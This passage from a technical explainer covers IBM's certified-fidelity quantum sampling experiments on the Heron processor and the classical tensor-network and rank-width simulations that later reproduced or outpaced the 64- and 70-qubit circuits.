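To argue that harmless errors are rare, the team also assumes that the noise does not depend on which random circuit it chose. Circuits in the family differ in where the S gates go. An S gate is a Z rotation too, so it takes no pulse, and the hardware performs nearly the same operations for every circuit. But moving an S gate changes what an error becomes when traced back to the start of the circuit. A set of errors that is harmless in one circuit will probably be harmful in another, so noise that does not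 depend on where the S gates are should rarely be harmless. This reasoning applies less clearly to errors in the checks, because the team designs the checks for one particular circuit.

Within these limits, the noise can be strong, uneven and correlated across qubits and over time, which would make XEB unreliable.

The other failure that Martiel and colleagues describe is noise that matches the symmetries of the circuit. In the one-qubit example, a machine whose only errors were X errors would have a Clifford fidelity of 1, however often they occurred. With an X error in every run, the fidelity of the circuit with the T gate would be 0.5. The inequality would still hold, because the harmless share would be 100%. But a simulation that assumed ordinary noise would estimate a much smaller share and make the bound too high.

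On 64 qubits, the noise would need to follow patterns that span the whole circuit and depend on the position of every S gate. It's hard to think of a physical process that would produce such noise by chance.

### What "device dependent" means

Martiel and colleagues describe their certificate as "device dependent". It should persuade someone who trusts the apparatus and accepts the assumptions about its noise, but it does not let an outsider check that the published strings are right.

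The certificate doesn't use those strings. The figure of 0.38 came from 7,700 runs of the Clifford circuit, while the 1,389 published strings came from separate runs with T gates. Even with all the data, an outsider would have to trust that both sets of runs came from the same machine under the same conditions, and that it performed the measurements as described. The strings also aren't proof that a quantum computer produced them, since Qiu and colleagues' classical program produced strings for the same circuit with a nearly perfect XEB score of 1.009. Some other schemes let a sceptic test the output without trusting the machine, but they use different kinds of circuit.

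IBM described the certificate in its blog post as a "rigorous lower bound", and the inequality is rigorous under its assumptions. IBM wrote that the computation "carries enough information to certify its own quality", but the certificate also depends on information from outside the computation. The estimate of harmless errors comes from a classical simulation of assumed noise, and the assumption that T gates are noiseless comes mostly from knowledge of the hardware.

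Classical simulations have since allowed the certificate to be compared with the actual output. For the first circuit, Manabe and colleagues obtained a logarithmic XEB score of 0.350, with a 95% interval from 0.298 to 0.403, compared with the certified minimum of 0.284. For the revised circuit, Qiu and colleagues report a linear score of 0.390, with a standard error of 0.034, compared with the certified minimum of 0.349. They used probabilities computed by another researcher, K. Renaud.

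Manabe and colleagues caution that XEB and the certificate estimate different quantities. Comparing them requires the ideal probabilities to follow the Porter-Thomas curve and the errors to be thoroughly scrambled. Readout errors also tend to make XEB higher than the fidelity. The revised circuit's score is too uncertain to confirm a minimum of exactly 0.349, but the score would almost certainly have been much lower if the T gates had ruined most of the surviving runs. Two circuits have passed this test, which is good evidence that the assumptions roughly hold on IBM's hardware.

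No such comparison exists for the third circuit, which Qiu and colleagues could not simulate. It has seven checks instead of 12, and its certified fidelity is only 0.162. For now, the evidence of its accuracy comes from the certificate.

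## What the hardware experiments measured

The certified minimum of 0.349 for the revised circuit comes from a session of about five hours on IBM Boston, a Heron processor. Martiel and colleagues repeated the measurement in a second session with more variants of the circuit. Both sessions gave only a lower bound on the fidelity of the state with all 314 T gates and did not measure the fidelity itself.

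### Choosing and tuning the qubits

The 64 data qubits form a closed loop on the chip, and an ancilla can attach only to a data qubit that has a neighbour outside the loop. The team chose the loop first and accepted whatever ancilla positions came with it, because 2,336 of the circuit's 2,644 CZ gates join data qubits and only 308 involve an ancilla. The selection had three stages:

1. The team tested the whole chip and excluded qubits with a single-qubit gate error above 0.5% or a readout error above 2.5%. It also excluded connections whose CZ gates had errors above 1% or took longer than 98 nanoseconds, compared with the standard 68.
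2. A program searched the remaining qubits for the nine layouts with the lowest predicted error and the most room for ancillas.
3. The team tested those nine again and ranked them, because gates that run at the same time disturb one another (crosstalk), and the disturbance depends on the layout.

This left a loop with 19 possible ancillas, of which the team used 12.

The team also recalibrated the chip before each session. Microscopic defects in the materials can drain energy from a qubit, so the team adjusted the voltage on an electrode at each qubit to avoid interactions with them. It calibrated CZ gates simultaneously in batches so that the settings would account for crosstalk.

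The control signal for a CZ gate takes time to die away, so if another CZ gate follows closely, the remaining signal makes the qubits rotate slightly too far. The team measured this effect for several delays and added a small opposite rotation before each CZ gate. For qubits whose frequency kept changing, the team averaged ten consecutive measurements.

The results show what a carefully chosen part of the chip can do just after tuning, and an ordinary user's circuit would probably do worse. The selection and tuning don't bias the certificate, because the Clifford circuit and the circuit with T gates ran on the same qubits with the same settings.

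### Fifteen minutes of samples in a five-hour session

The team split the first session into 100 batches so that any drift would affect all variants of the circuit alike. Each batch ran every variant and every measurement setting, in random order, along with a test of the readout. It did so with five of the 50 sets of random Pauli operators that turn systematic errors into random ones. Ten batches in a row covered all 50 sets, and every variant used the same 50.

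The machine produced the 1,389 published strings in small batches over about five hours, interleaved with 60 million runs of Clifford variants. The T-gate circuit itself ran 3.5 million times.

Martiel and colleagues state that those 3.5 million runs took a total of 14.5 minutes (870 seconds), but their table of results lists 972 seconds (16.2 minutes), and they do not explain the difference. The table's figure is a share of the machine time recorded by IBM's Qiskit software, in proportion to the number of runs, so it may include overheads such as loading each batch. The shorter figure may exclude those overheads, because the standard delay between runs was 250 microseconds, and 3.5 million such delays add up to 875 seconds. For the first circuit, the team also lists 972 seconds for the same number of runs, which agrees with the stated 16.1 minutes.

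The difference matters because classical computers are close in speed. Qiu and colleagues sampled the revised circuit in 864 seconds on eight graphics processors, which ties with the shorter figure and is about 11% faster than the longer one.

Neither figure includes the time needed to certify the result. Measuring the 80 stabilizers of the Clifford circuit took 5,551 seconds, nearly six times as long as collecting the samples. Sampling and certification together take almost two hours of machine time, not counting the control experiments.

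### Control experiments on the revised circuit

In the control experiments, the team replaced T gates with other gates or used fewer T gates. The ± values in the table are standard errors.

| Gates added | Method | Result | After readout correction | Runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First session** | | | | |
| None | DFE | 0.38 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.0383% |
| 314 S | DFE | 0.38 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.0379% |
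| 314 Z | DFE | 0.38 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.0377% |
| 314 T | Bound only | At least 0.349 | – | 0.040% |
| **Second session** | | | | |
| None | DFE | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 0.040% |
| 5 S | DFE | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.041% |
| 5 T | DFE | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 0.0405% |
| 75 S | DFE | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.040% |
| 75 T | XEB | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.040% |
| 314 S | DFE | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.042% |
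| 314 T | Bound only | At least 0.335 | – | 0.042% |

Each DFE result in the first session comes from 80 observables and 20 million runs. In the second session, the team used 40 observables and usually 5 million runs. The second session's bound is lower mainly because using fewer observables widens the margin of error.

A Z gate only flips the signs of some stabilizers. The control software implements Z, S and T gates as phase shifts. If it had ignored the 314 Z gates or put them in the wrong places, about half of the measured signs would almost certainly have disagreed with the predictions, and the fidelity would have been close to zero. The measured fidelity of 0.38 shows that the phase shifts work, but it provides little evidence about how T gates affect errors, because a Z gate never changes one kind of error into another.

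An S gate turns an X error that passes through it into a Y error, so an error that was harmless in the original circuit can become harmful. The bound allows for the same kind of loss when T gates are inserted, but the circuit with S gates is still a Clifford circuit, so the team could measure its fidelity directly. If such losses had been common, the measured fidelity would have dropped below 0.38.

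The S gates also make it possible to test for Z errors at the places where T gates go, which the error checks cannot detect. A badly made phase shift would cause this kind of error, and DFE would detect it as a loss of fidelity. Going by the rounded figures, the 314 S gates lowered the fidelity by at most about 0.03, so on average fewer than one in 4,000 caused a Z error. If the phase shifts were always wrong by the same percentage, T gates would cause even fewer errors, because they turn the qubit half as far. This seems stronger evidence for nearly noiseless T gates than the acceptance rates are.

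The S-gate control can rule out a fidelity loss from T gates several times larger than the simulated estimate of at most 0.010, but it is not precise enough to confirm that estimate.

### Fidelity with five T gates, and a score with 75

Only one of the DFE measurements used a circuit with real T gates, and that circuit had five. With so few, a program can still work out which Pauli products to measure, building each product one qubit at a time. For each of the 64 qubits, it calculates the odds of choosing X, Y, Z or nothing, given the choices so far, and picks one at random using those odds. Calculating the odds takes four simulations per qubit, or 256 for each of the 40 products, and each simulation uses a larger circuit built from copies of the original.

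The machine then has to measure the products. Some have small averages, which take more runs to estimate precisely, so the team gave more runs to the products with smaller averages. It used 35 million runs in total for this variant, seven times as many as for the Clifford circuits in the same session.

The result of 0.42 is higher than the 0.38 measured without T gates, but it isn't evidence that T gates help. With these standard errors, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in six. The measurement could have exposed a serious fault in the T gates or in how the team applied them. But five is less than 2% of 314, so slight damage from each gate would not have shown up.

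DFE was no longer practical with 75 T gates, so the team switched to XEB. The quantum computer took 856 seconds to complete 3 million runs, which gave 1,197 usable strings. Computing the ideal probability of each string took an average of 54,041 seconds, or about 15 hours, on 56 processor threads. A single 56-thread machine would have taken about two years to process all the strings. For the first circuit, which also had 75 T gates, the same check took an average of 1,046 seconds per string.

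The state with 75 T gates had an XEB score of 0.38, equal to the DFE fidelity measured without T gates. Readout errors lower XEB less than DFE, because a string with a misread bit contributes zero to the XEB score on average, rather than a negative amount. The equal results therefore imply that the state with 75 T gates was somewhat worse.

Correcting both fidelities for readout errors gives 0.51 ± 0.05 with 75 T gates and 0.59 ± 0.03 without them. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The result is consistent with the claim that T gates do little damage, but also with a loss of up to about a third of the fidelity. The check would have revealed a much larger loss.

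The remaining 239 T gates had no such test until others computed the XEB score of the 314-gate strings. That score supports the bound but does not measure fidelity.

### How precise the figures are

Without assuming a normal distribution, the team could guarantee only that the Clifford fidelity was at least 0.11 in the first session. It could not guarantee a fidelity above zero in the second, because the margin of error for 40 stabilizers, 0.39, exceeded the measured fidelity of 0.38.

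The data suggest that this stricter limit is too pessimistic. About 96 runs survived for each of the 80 stabilizers. If every stabilizer had a true average of 0.38, chance alone would give the overall result a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.38^2}{80\times 96}} \approx 0.011.$$

The team reports a standard error of 0.01. If that figure reflects the spread of the 80 results, as standard errors usually do, there is no sign that some stabilizers were much worse than others.

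A random sample of 80 stabilizers could have missed a small group with very low averages, but it would miss a group containing 5% of all stabilizers less than 2% of the time. Even if every stabilizer in that group had an average of −1, the worst possible value, and the rest averaged 0.38, the true fidelity would be 0.31.

The readout-corrected fidelity of 0.55 depends on a separate calibration, in which the machine read out known states about a million times. The team used the results to estimate how much misreading shrinks the average of each Pauli product, then divided each measured average by that factor. The corrected figure is a better estimate of the state's fidelity just before measurement. But the published strings include the misread bits, so the uncorrected 0.38 is the more cautious estimate of their quality.

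The full set of syndromes is a more sensitive test of the T gates than the acceptance rates, since it uses all 3.5 million runs, including the rejected ones. New X or Y errors from the T gates would make some syndromes more common, but Martiel and colleagues found excellent agreement between the syndrome distributions of all the variants. The agreement is also good evidence that the noise stayed the same across variants, which the bound requires.

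### Drift during and between sessions

As the first circuit's sessions went on, the share of accepted runs fell by more than chance would explain. The team suspected that the calibration was becoming outdated or that defects in the chip were shifting. Halfway through the second session, the team stopped for about an hour to recalibrate the single-qubit gates, the readout and the electrode voltages. It did not recalibrate the CZ gates because they take the longest. The acceptance rate visibly rose afterwards.

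The rate also varied between sessions. For the first circuit without T gates, it was 0.059% in one session and 0.067% in the other. This change was much larger than any difference the T gates made, and it shows why the team had to mix the variants together. If they had compared variants run on different days, they could easily have mistaken a change in the machine for an effect of the T gates.

Mixing the variants spreads the good and bad periods fairly evenly over all of them, so the bound describes the session as a whole. The device still drifts, so strings from a bad hour probably have lower fidelity than strings from a good one. Longer sessions would give more data but also allow more drift, and Martiel and colleagues say they do not yet know which calibrations to repeat, or how often.

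### The first circuit's run

The team also ran the first circuit on IBM Boston, with similar controls.

| | First circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 97 | 76 |
| Runs with all T gates | 3.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Strings accepted | 2,051 | 1,389 |
| Stated sampling time | 16.1 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| Clifford fidelity | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.01 |
| Clifford fidelity after readout correction | 0.57 ± 0.02 | 0.55 ± 0.02 |
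| Bound with all T gates | 0.284 | 0.349 |
| Bound from the second session | 0.278 | 0.335 |

The revised circuit has a certified fidelity of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for the original, but after correction for readout errors the two circuits have about the same fidelity. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from better readout rather than from fewer errors during the computation.

The first circuit's readout errors fit this explanation. Its data qubits had an average readout error of 0.54%, and the worst was misread 7.5% of the time. A random stabilizer involves about three quarters of the 70 qubits, so misreading should reduce its average to roughly 0.57 times the true value. The measured ratio is 0.32/0.57, or 0.56.

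The first circuit's controls gave similar results. The fidelity was 0.310 with S gates in all 468 places and 0.315 with Z gates, each with a standard error of 0.009. With five T gates it was 0.30 ± 0.01, and the XEB score with 75 T gates was 0.36 ± 0.03. After readout correction, the 75-gate result was 0.53 ± 0.04, compared with 0.56 ± 0.02 without T gates. These values agree slightly more closely than those for the revised circuit. The experiment again only bounded the fidelity with all 468 T gates, although Manabe and colleagues later obtained a compatible score from the published strings.

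## How the first circuit was simulated classically

To score the published strings, Manabe and colleagues needed the ideal probability of each one with all 468 T gates in the circuit. The IBM and Chicago team's own method had been practical with 75 T gates, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of T gates. Manabe and colleagues instead used tensor network contraction, ordering the calculation so that the number of T gates didn't affect the running time.

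Hidetaka Manabe and Feng Pan work at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Hanfeng Gu works at NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors they used. Pan had already worked on simulating Google's 2019 Sycamore experiment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *Another axe swung at the Sycamore* how Pan and a colleague used 60 graphics processors for a few days to produce a million high-scoring strings. The strings were not independent samples, because they all had the same values for about 20 of their 53 bits. Pan later worked with Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, who used 1,432 graphics processors to sample the circuit seven times faster than Google's chip had (*Leapfrogging Sycamore*, 2025).

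### Circuits as linked arrays

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A list has one index and a table has two. A single-qubit gate is a 2 × 2 table, with one index for the qubit's value before the gate and one for its value afterwards. When one gate follows another on the same qubit, the value after the first is the value before the second, so their tensors share an index. A whole circuit is therefore a network of tensors linked by shared indices.

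To find the amplitude of one output string, a program sets the input values to 0 and the output values to match the string. It then contracts the network by merging two arrays at a time, multiplying matching entries and summing the products over every value of the shared indices. The single number left after the last merger is the amplitude.

Every order of merging gives the same answer, but some orders take far more work. To multiply a list of 1,000 numbers by two tables of 1,000 × 1,000, a program can merge the tables first, which takes about a billion multiplications. Or it can apply the tables to the list one after the other, which takes two million. In a large network, a bad order also creates arrays that are too big to store. The width of an order $P$ measures this:

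$$W(P) = \max_t \log_2 |T_t|,$$

where $|T_t|$ is the number of entries in array $T_t$, and the maximum is over all the arrays that appear along the way. Each extra unit of width doubles the size of the largest array.

The CZ gates in IBM's circuits suit this method well. A CZ gate does nothing to the second qubit if the first is 0, and applies Z to it if the first is 1. The gate therefore splits into two small arrays, one on each qubit, linked by an index with only two values, so the first circuit's 2,415 CZ gates become 4,830 arrays. The single-qubit gates, including the T gates, merge into these arrays without adding links.

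### Sweeping along the chain

Manabe and colleagues worked from one end of the chain to the other, covering each qubit's whole history before moving on to the next, instead of following all $2^{70}$ amplitudes forward in time.

For example, suppose that six qubits in a row go through four layers of CZ gates. Layers 1 and 3 join qubits 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, while layers 2 and 4 join qubits 2–3 and 4–5. Qubit 1 has a Hadamard gate before layer 1, another between layers 1 and 3, and a third just before the measurement. The sweep finds the amplitude of 000000 as follows:

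1. Qubit 1 affects the others only through its CZ gates with qubit 2, in layers 1 and 3. The program makes a table of qubit 1's contribution to the amplitude for each pair of values it could have at those two moments.
2. Qubit 2 also has CZ gates with qubit 3, in layers 2 and 4. For each pair of values that qubit 2 could have at those moments, the program adds up the contributions from all four rows of the first table. This gives a new table with four rows, which contains everything about qubits 1 and 2 that matters to the rest of the chain. The program can now discard the first table.
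3. The program does the same for qubits 3, 4 and 5.
4. Qubit 6 has no neighbour on its other side, so adding it leaves a single number, the amplitude.

The table from step 1 is below. The last column shows what happens if qubit 1 also has a T gate just after layer 1, with $\omega = e^{i\pi/4}$ as before.

| Value in layer 1 | Value in layer 3 | Contribution | Contribution with a T gate |
|---|---|---|---|
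| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 $\omega$ |
| 1 | 1 | −0.354 | −0.354 $\omega$ |

Like any other single-qubit gate, the T gate changes two of the numbers but adds no rows, so the 468 T gates in IBM's circuit didn't make the sweep any harder.

Simulating this small circuit forward in time would require storing 64 amplitudes. The sweep instead passes a table of four rows from qubit to qubit, however long the chain is. But every two additional layers add another CZ gate between each pair of neighbours, which doubles the number of rows. In IBM's 70-layer circuit, 35 CZ gates join each pair, so the table has $2^{35}$ rows, or about 34 billion. At eight bytes per row, the table takes up 256 GiB (about 275 gigabytes).

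The real program adds each qubit one small array at a time, and some of these arrays would briefly give the table a 36th index, doubling its size. When that is about to happen, the program first merges the array with the next one on the same qubit. The merged pair has at most four indices and usually shares two of them with the table. Those two disappear in the merger and the other two take their place, so the table stays the same size. Manabe and colleagues proved that this keeps the width at half the number of layers, rounded up, for any open chain of $n \geq 4$ qubits with between 7 and $2n$ layers of CZ gates. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to at most

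$$n\,d\,2^{\lceil d/2 \rceil},$$

where $d$ is the number of layers. More qubits therefore make the calculation longer only in proportion, while more layers make it exponentially longer.

Physicists already used sideways sweeps to study long chains of interacting particles. Manabe and colleagues, who call the method standard, worked out an exact schedule for this type of circuit and showed how good the schedule was.

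The sweep needs a chain with open ends so that it has a place to start. The revised circuit is a ring, which has no ends. The sweep also relies on the CZ gate needing a link with only two values. Most two-qubit gates need a link with four, which would raise the width for a circuit of this size from 35 to 69. But most of those gates are not Clifford gates, so IBM's error checks would not work with them.

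### Why IBM's estimate was too high

The IBM and Chicago team had considered tensor network contraction, using cotengra, a program that searches for good contraction orders in networks of any shape. In the best order it found, the largest array had $2^{43}$ entries, 256 times as many as the sweep needs. When the team limited arrays to $2^{30}$ entries, roughly what fits on one modern graphics processor, the resulting order needed more arithmetic. Manabe and colleagues caution that the two groups may have counted somewhat differently, so the memory saving might not be exactly 256-fold.

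There are far too many possible orders for 4,830 arrays to try them all, so cotengra tries some and improves on the best. Manabe and colleagues ran the same kind of search on 70-qubit circuits of various depths, stopping each search after 128 attempts in a row without improvement. For shallow circuits, the search sometimes found an order that took slightly less arithmetic than the sweep. Its results got worse relative to the sweep as the circuits got deeper, and at 70 layers they required much more arithmetic and a much larger width. The network is a regular rectangle, and as it grew, the search became less likely to find the simple order that follows its shape.

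A search like this can only set an upper limit on how hard a circuit is to simulate. Even the estimate of $2^{43}$ entries was not completely out of reach, because an array of that size would just about fit in the combined memory of 1,024 H100 graphics processors, and Pan and others have run contractions on up to that many. With the same memory, the sweep could handle an open chain with up to 86 layers.

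The team's other evidence against tensor networks came from entanglement. They divided the 70 qubits into two groups in 100 million random ways. Every time, the two groups shared at least as much entanglement as 30 separate pairs of qubits like the one in the two-qubit example. The team inferred that a simulation that split the state along such a division would take at least $2^{30}$ operations, but a graphics processor can do that many, about a billion, in well under a second.

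They also tested a popular method that follows the circuit forward in time and stores the state as a row of linked arrays, one for each qubit. They estimated that each link would need about $2^{30}$ values, which would exceed the memory of Frontier, one of the largest American supercomputers. That estimate seems reasonable for this method, because an array in the middle of the row has a link on each side and would have about $2^{61}$ entries. The sweep avoids such large arrays because its table needs links on only one side, to the qubits it has not yet reached.

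Manabe and colleagues also checked whether any order had a smaller width than the sweep. They used Ratcatcher, a 1994 algorithm that determines whether any order has a width below a given value. It works on networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without any links crossing. They tested 70-qubit circuits with 10, 20 and so on up to 70 layers, and in each case Ratcatcher ruled out every width smaller than the sweep's. The smallest possible width for the first circuit is therefore 35.

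This result applies to exact contraction of the whole network. A program can use less memory by fixing the values of some links and contracting the network separately for each combination of values, but for circuits like this one, even halving the largest array requires much more arithmetic. Approximate methods might also need less memory, so the sweep sets only an upper limit on how hard the first circuit is to simulate.

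### The run on 256 graphics processors

Manabe and colleagues first tried the method on a single consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The card could handle 70 qubits with up to 60 layers, using about 9 GiB at that depth. The remaining ten layers multiply the size of the table by 32, so they divided the table for the full circuit among eight H100s in one machine, or node. They also compared their usual number format with a more precise one on circuits of up to 56 layers. The resulting probability distributions differed by less than one part in a million, far too little to affect the score.

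The program fixed the first 62 bits of the output and left the last eight open, so each contraction produced the amplitudes of all 256 strings that began with those 62 bits. This took little more arithmetic than computing a single amplitude. The program swept through the first 62 qubits as usual, then swept inwards from the other end of the chain through only the first 16 layers of the last eight qubits. After joining the two results, it went through the remaining layers of those eight qubits in time order. Manabe and colleagues proved that up to 17 bits can stay open in this circuit without increasing the width.

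They ran one contraction for each of the 2,051 published strings, spread over 32 nodes. One node handled 67 strings and the others 64 each. The first contraction on each node took an average of 55 seconds, including setup, and later ones took 32 seconds. The longest job took 37 minutes and 16 seconds. With 256 graphics processors, that comes to about 159 GPU-hours.

The contractions were independent, so they could also run on fewer machines. At the same speed, a single eight-processor node would finish all 2,051 strings in a little over 18 hours.

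### From probabilities to samples

To do the quantum computer's task classically, a program has to generate new strings, not just compute the probabilities of existing ones. Manabe and colleagues describe how to do this with one contraction per string:

1. The program chooses the first 62 bits by coin toss.
2. It computes the probabilities of all 256 strings that begin with those bits.
3. It picks one of the 256 at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

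Step 1 treats every choice of the first 62 bits as equally likely, which is almost true. If the probabilities follow the Porter-Thomas curve, different groups of 256 strings have similar total probabilities, because the high and low values in each group largely average out. The resulting samples have a total variation distance of about 0.025 from the ideal. A more accurate method picks a whole string uniformly at random, computes its probability, and keeps or rejects it based on that probability. This reduces the distance to about 0.00005 but requires around ten times as many amplitude calculations per sample.

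Manabe and colleagues did not report generating a set of samples like this, but they estimated how long it would take. The program only has to match the quantum computer's fidelity. Researchers in this field usually treat 2,051 strings with a fidelity of 0.284 as equivalent to 583 perfect samples mixed with 1,468 uniformly random strings. Generating the random strings takes almost no time. The 583 contractions needed for the perfect samples would take 5.2 hours on one node, or 10.6 minutes on 32.

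| | What it produces | Status | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer | 2,051 strings | Done | 16.1 minutes |
| 256 graphics processors | Probabilities of those strings | Done | 37.3 minutes |
| 256 graphics processors | 2,051 new strings of similar quality | Projected | 10.6 minutes |

The projection is quite reliable because a sampler would run the same contractions that Manabe and colleagues had already run 2,051 times, except that the first 62 bits would come from coin tosses instead of IBM's published strings.

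The choice of fidelity matters a little more, because 0.284 is a lower bound and the true figure is probably higher. At a fidelity of 0.35, the program would need 719 perfect samples, which would take about 12.7 minutes at the measured speeds. At 0.40, it would take a little over 14 minutes, which is still less than the quantum run took.

These comparisons are between 256 graphics processors and one quantum chip, and different amounts of hardware would change which is faster. At a fidelity of 0.284, about 21 nodes would match the chip's 16.1 minutes. The claim of quantum advantage doesn't depend on which is faster, though. It fails for this circuit because even a single node could do the task in an afternoon.

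### What the probabilities showed

A classical calculation disproved, for the first circuit, IBM's claim in its July press release that the computation was "beyond the reach of leading classical simulation methods". The calculation also provided the first direct test of the strings from the full circuit, and they passed.

The strings' logarithmic XEB score was 0.350, with a standard error of 0.027. The 95% interval, from 0.298 to 0.403, lies above IBM's lower bound of 0.284 and includes the 0.32 that IBM had measured without T gates. The geometric mean of the strings' ideal probabilities was 0.80 times the average over all possible strings. This ratio would be 0.56 for strings generated by coin tosses and 1.53 for strings from a perfect sampler.

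The score is 13 standard errors above zero, so chance cannot explain it. Interpreting it as a fidelity still requires the usual assumptions about Porter-Thomas probabilities and scrambled errors. The standard error provides a small check on these assumptions. If 35% of the strings were perfect samples and the rest were uniformly random, it would be 0.0272, close to the reported 0.0269. Other mixtures could give a similar standard error, but a large departure from the assumptions might well have produced a noticeably different one.

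IBM published the strings and the bound before Manabe and colleagues calculated the score, so it could not have adjusted either to fit the score.

The revised IBM paper presents the result as an independent validation of the first experiment. That seems fair for the calculation posted in August. Manabe, Gu and Pan did not co-write the original paper, and they were challenging its main claim. A very low score would have strengthened their challenge further, so they had no obvious reason to want a good one. But they relied on IBM for the strings and the circuit description, so only the computation of the probabilities was independent.

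Their later assessments are less independent because they are now co-authors of the revised paper. The same may be true of the second version of their own paper, since they may already have been working with IBM when they posted it. The August result is easier to check because they published the amplitudes and the contraction orders. Another group with eight H100s could recompute the probability of any published string in about a minute.

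## What it would take to simulate the revised circuit

Simulating the revised circuit takes about two hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The circuit appeared on the Quantum Advantage Tracker on 11 September 2026. Eleven days later, K. Renaud posted exact probabilities for the 1,389 strings that the quantum computer had produced from the circuit. In early November, Qiu and colleagues adapted Renaud's code to generate 1,389 new strings on eight NVIDIA H200s, using about five seconds of processor time per string.

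According to earlier estimates, the same simulation was far from feasible. None of those estimates covered the method that worked, though most still look reasonable for the methods they did cover.

### Why closing the chain stops the sweep

The sweep that simulated the first circuit has no free end to start from on a ring. Wherever it starts, the first qubit has neighbours on both sides, so the table has to cover two sets of links until the sweep comes full circle. Manabe and colleagues found that the width for a ring of $n$ qubits and $d$ layers is $\min(n,d)$. The width for the revised circuit is 64, so the sweep is no better than storing all $2^{64}$ amplitudes.

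A program can instead cut the ring open. Each CZ gate between the last qubit and the first passes on one of two values. Fixing all of those values in advance leaves an open chain, and the sweep works again. But the program has to repeat the sweep for every combination of fixed values and add up the results. This saves memory without saving arithmetic, as the estimates by Manabe and colleagues for 70 qubits and 70 layers show:

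| Layout | Entries in largest array | Operations for one amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Open chain, CZ gates | $2^{35}$ | $2^{48.2}$ |
| Ring, CZ gates | $2^{70}$ | $2^{83.2}$ |
| Ring, cut open | $2^{35}$ | $2^{83.2}$ |
| Open chain, general two-qubit gates | $2^{69}$ | $2^{83.2}$ |

Closing this chain adds only one CZ gate to every other layer, 35 in all, but multiplies the arithmetic needed to simulate the circuit by about 34 billion.

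Computing one exact output probability for the revised circuit would take an estimated $10^{25.93}$ operations. At an assumed combined speed of 1.81 PFLOP/s, or $1.81 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic steps per second, 1,024 H100 processors would need about 1,500 years if each operation were one step. But the arrays contain complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers and adding the result to a total takes eight steps, which raises the time to about 12,000 years.

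The larger figure is probably closer, because the first circuit's contractions took 32 seconds on an eight-processor machine. At the machine's measured speed, they should have taken about two seconds at one step per operation and 19 seconds at eight.

The assumed speed is a conservative tenth of what 1,024 processors could achieve separately, because sharing one enormous array requires constant communication. Smaller groups of processors, each working on its own combination of fixed values, would lose less time to communication. Even at ten times the assumed speed, computing one probability would take more than a century.

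The IBM and Chicago team also used cotengra to search for contraction orders. The best order it found without a memory limit required an array of $2^{71}$ entries, 128 times as many as in the full list of amplitudes. As with the first circuit, the generic search missed a simpler order.

### The method that worked

Tensor network contraction, as both groups used it, treats every single-qubit gate as if it could be anything. That helped with the first circuit, because it made the 468 T gates free. With the ring it wastes information, since nearly all of the circuit is Clifford. Renaud's method uses that fact:

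1. The program replaces each T gate with an extra qubit. A controlled-NOT gate copies the data qubit's value to the extra qubit, and the program will later multiply by $\omega = e^{i\pi/4}$ whenever that value is 1. What remains is a Clifford circuit on 64 + 314 = 378 qubits.
2. The program writes the state of this larger circuit as a graph, with a dot for each qubit. All bitstrings have amplitudes of equal size, and each line between two dots flips the sign when both are 1. Every Clifford state has this form, apart from some single-qubit gates.
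3. The program goes through the dots one at a time, adding up the contributions of the extra qubits' possible values and keeping the partial sums in a table.

The table can be much smaller than the number of dots suggests. Suppose the program has processed four dots, and each has a line to both of the two dots that remain. The four dots have 16 combinations of values, but the signs on those lines depend only on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the table needs only two rows.

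A grid of 0s and 1s records which processed dots have lines to which remaining dots. In general the table needs $2^\rho$ rows, where $\rho$ is the rank of this grid, calculated with the rule that $1 + 1 = 0$. The width of an order is the largest $\rho$ reached as the dots are processed in that order, and the linear rank-width is the smallest width of any order.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed another simulation method whose memory use depends on linear rank-width. The memory use of ordinary tensor network methods depends on treewidth, which measures how far a network is from a simple branching tree. For example, a network of 100 dots that are all connected to one another has a treewidth of 99 but a linear rank-width of 1.

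Kuyanov and Kissinger (2026) published a contraction method based on the same general idea in March 2026, before IBM announced the first circuit. It takes time proportional to about $4^R$, where $R$ is the width of a branching version of such an order. In their tests, it often needed several orders of magnitude less arithmetic than a popular tensor network program. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so they used rules of thumb to find good ones. The IBM and Chicago team cited this work but did not report running the method on the full circuit.

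Renaud found the best known order for the revised circuit, with a width of 36. Qiu and colleagues split the sum into four parts of width 34. The table for each part takes 128 GiB, which just fits in the memory of one H200. Each calculation takes 4.9 seconds and gives the amplitudes of all $2^{20}$ strings that share their first 44 bits. The contraction estimate for just one probability was at least nine trillion times longer in processor time.

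### Why 314 T gates cost so little

The T gates are mostly near the end of the circuit, where the error checks leave room for them. Qiu and colleagues proved a limit on the width that makes the effect of this visible. For any layer at which one divides the circuit into an early and a late part,

$$w \le \min\{n,\ \kappa + e + 1 + g\}.$$

- $\kappa$ is the number of independent T gates in the early part.
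- $e$ is the entanglement, in bits, that the early Clifford gates create across the cuts of a sweep around the ring.
- $g$ counts the late two-qubit gates that cross those cuts.

Each T gate becomes a rotation about some Pauli product when it is moved back to the start of the circuit. The gates are "independent" if the X parts do not cancel in any combination of these products.

Late T gates do not appear in the formula because each one makes the calculation a little longer without enlarging the table. For a division after layer 52 of the revised circuit, the limit is 2 + 31 + 1 + 22 = 56, of which the T gates contribute only 2. A more careful version of the argument lowers the limit to 43, and the order actually used does better than that.

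The lowest possible width may be much smaller than 36. Qiu and colleagues checked every subset of a 28-dot piece of the graph, which proved only that no order has a width below 10. Each reduction of the width by one would halve the memory needed.

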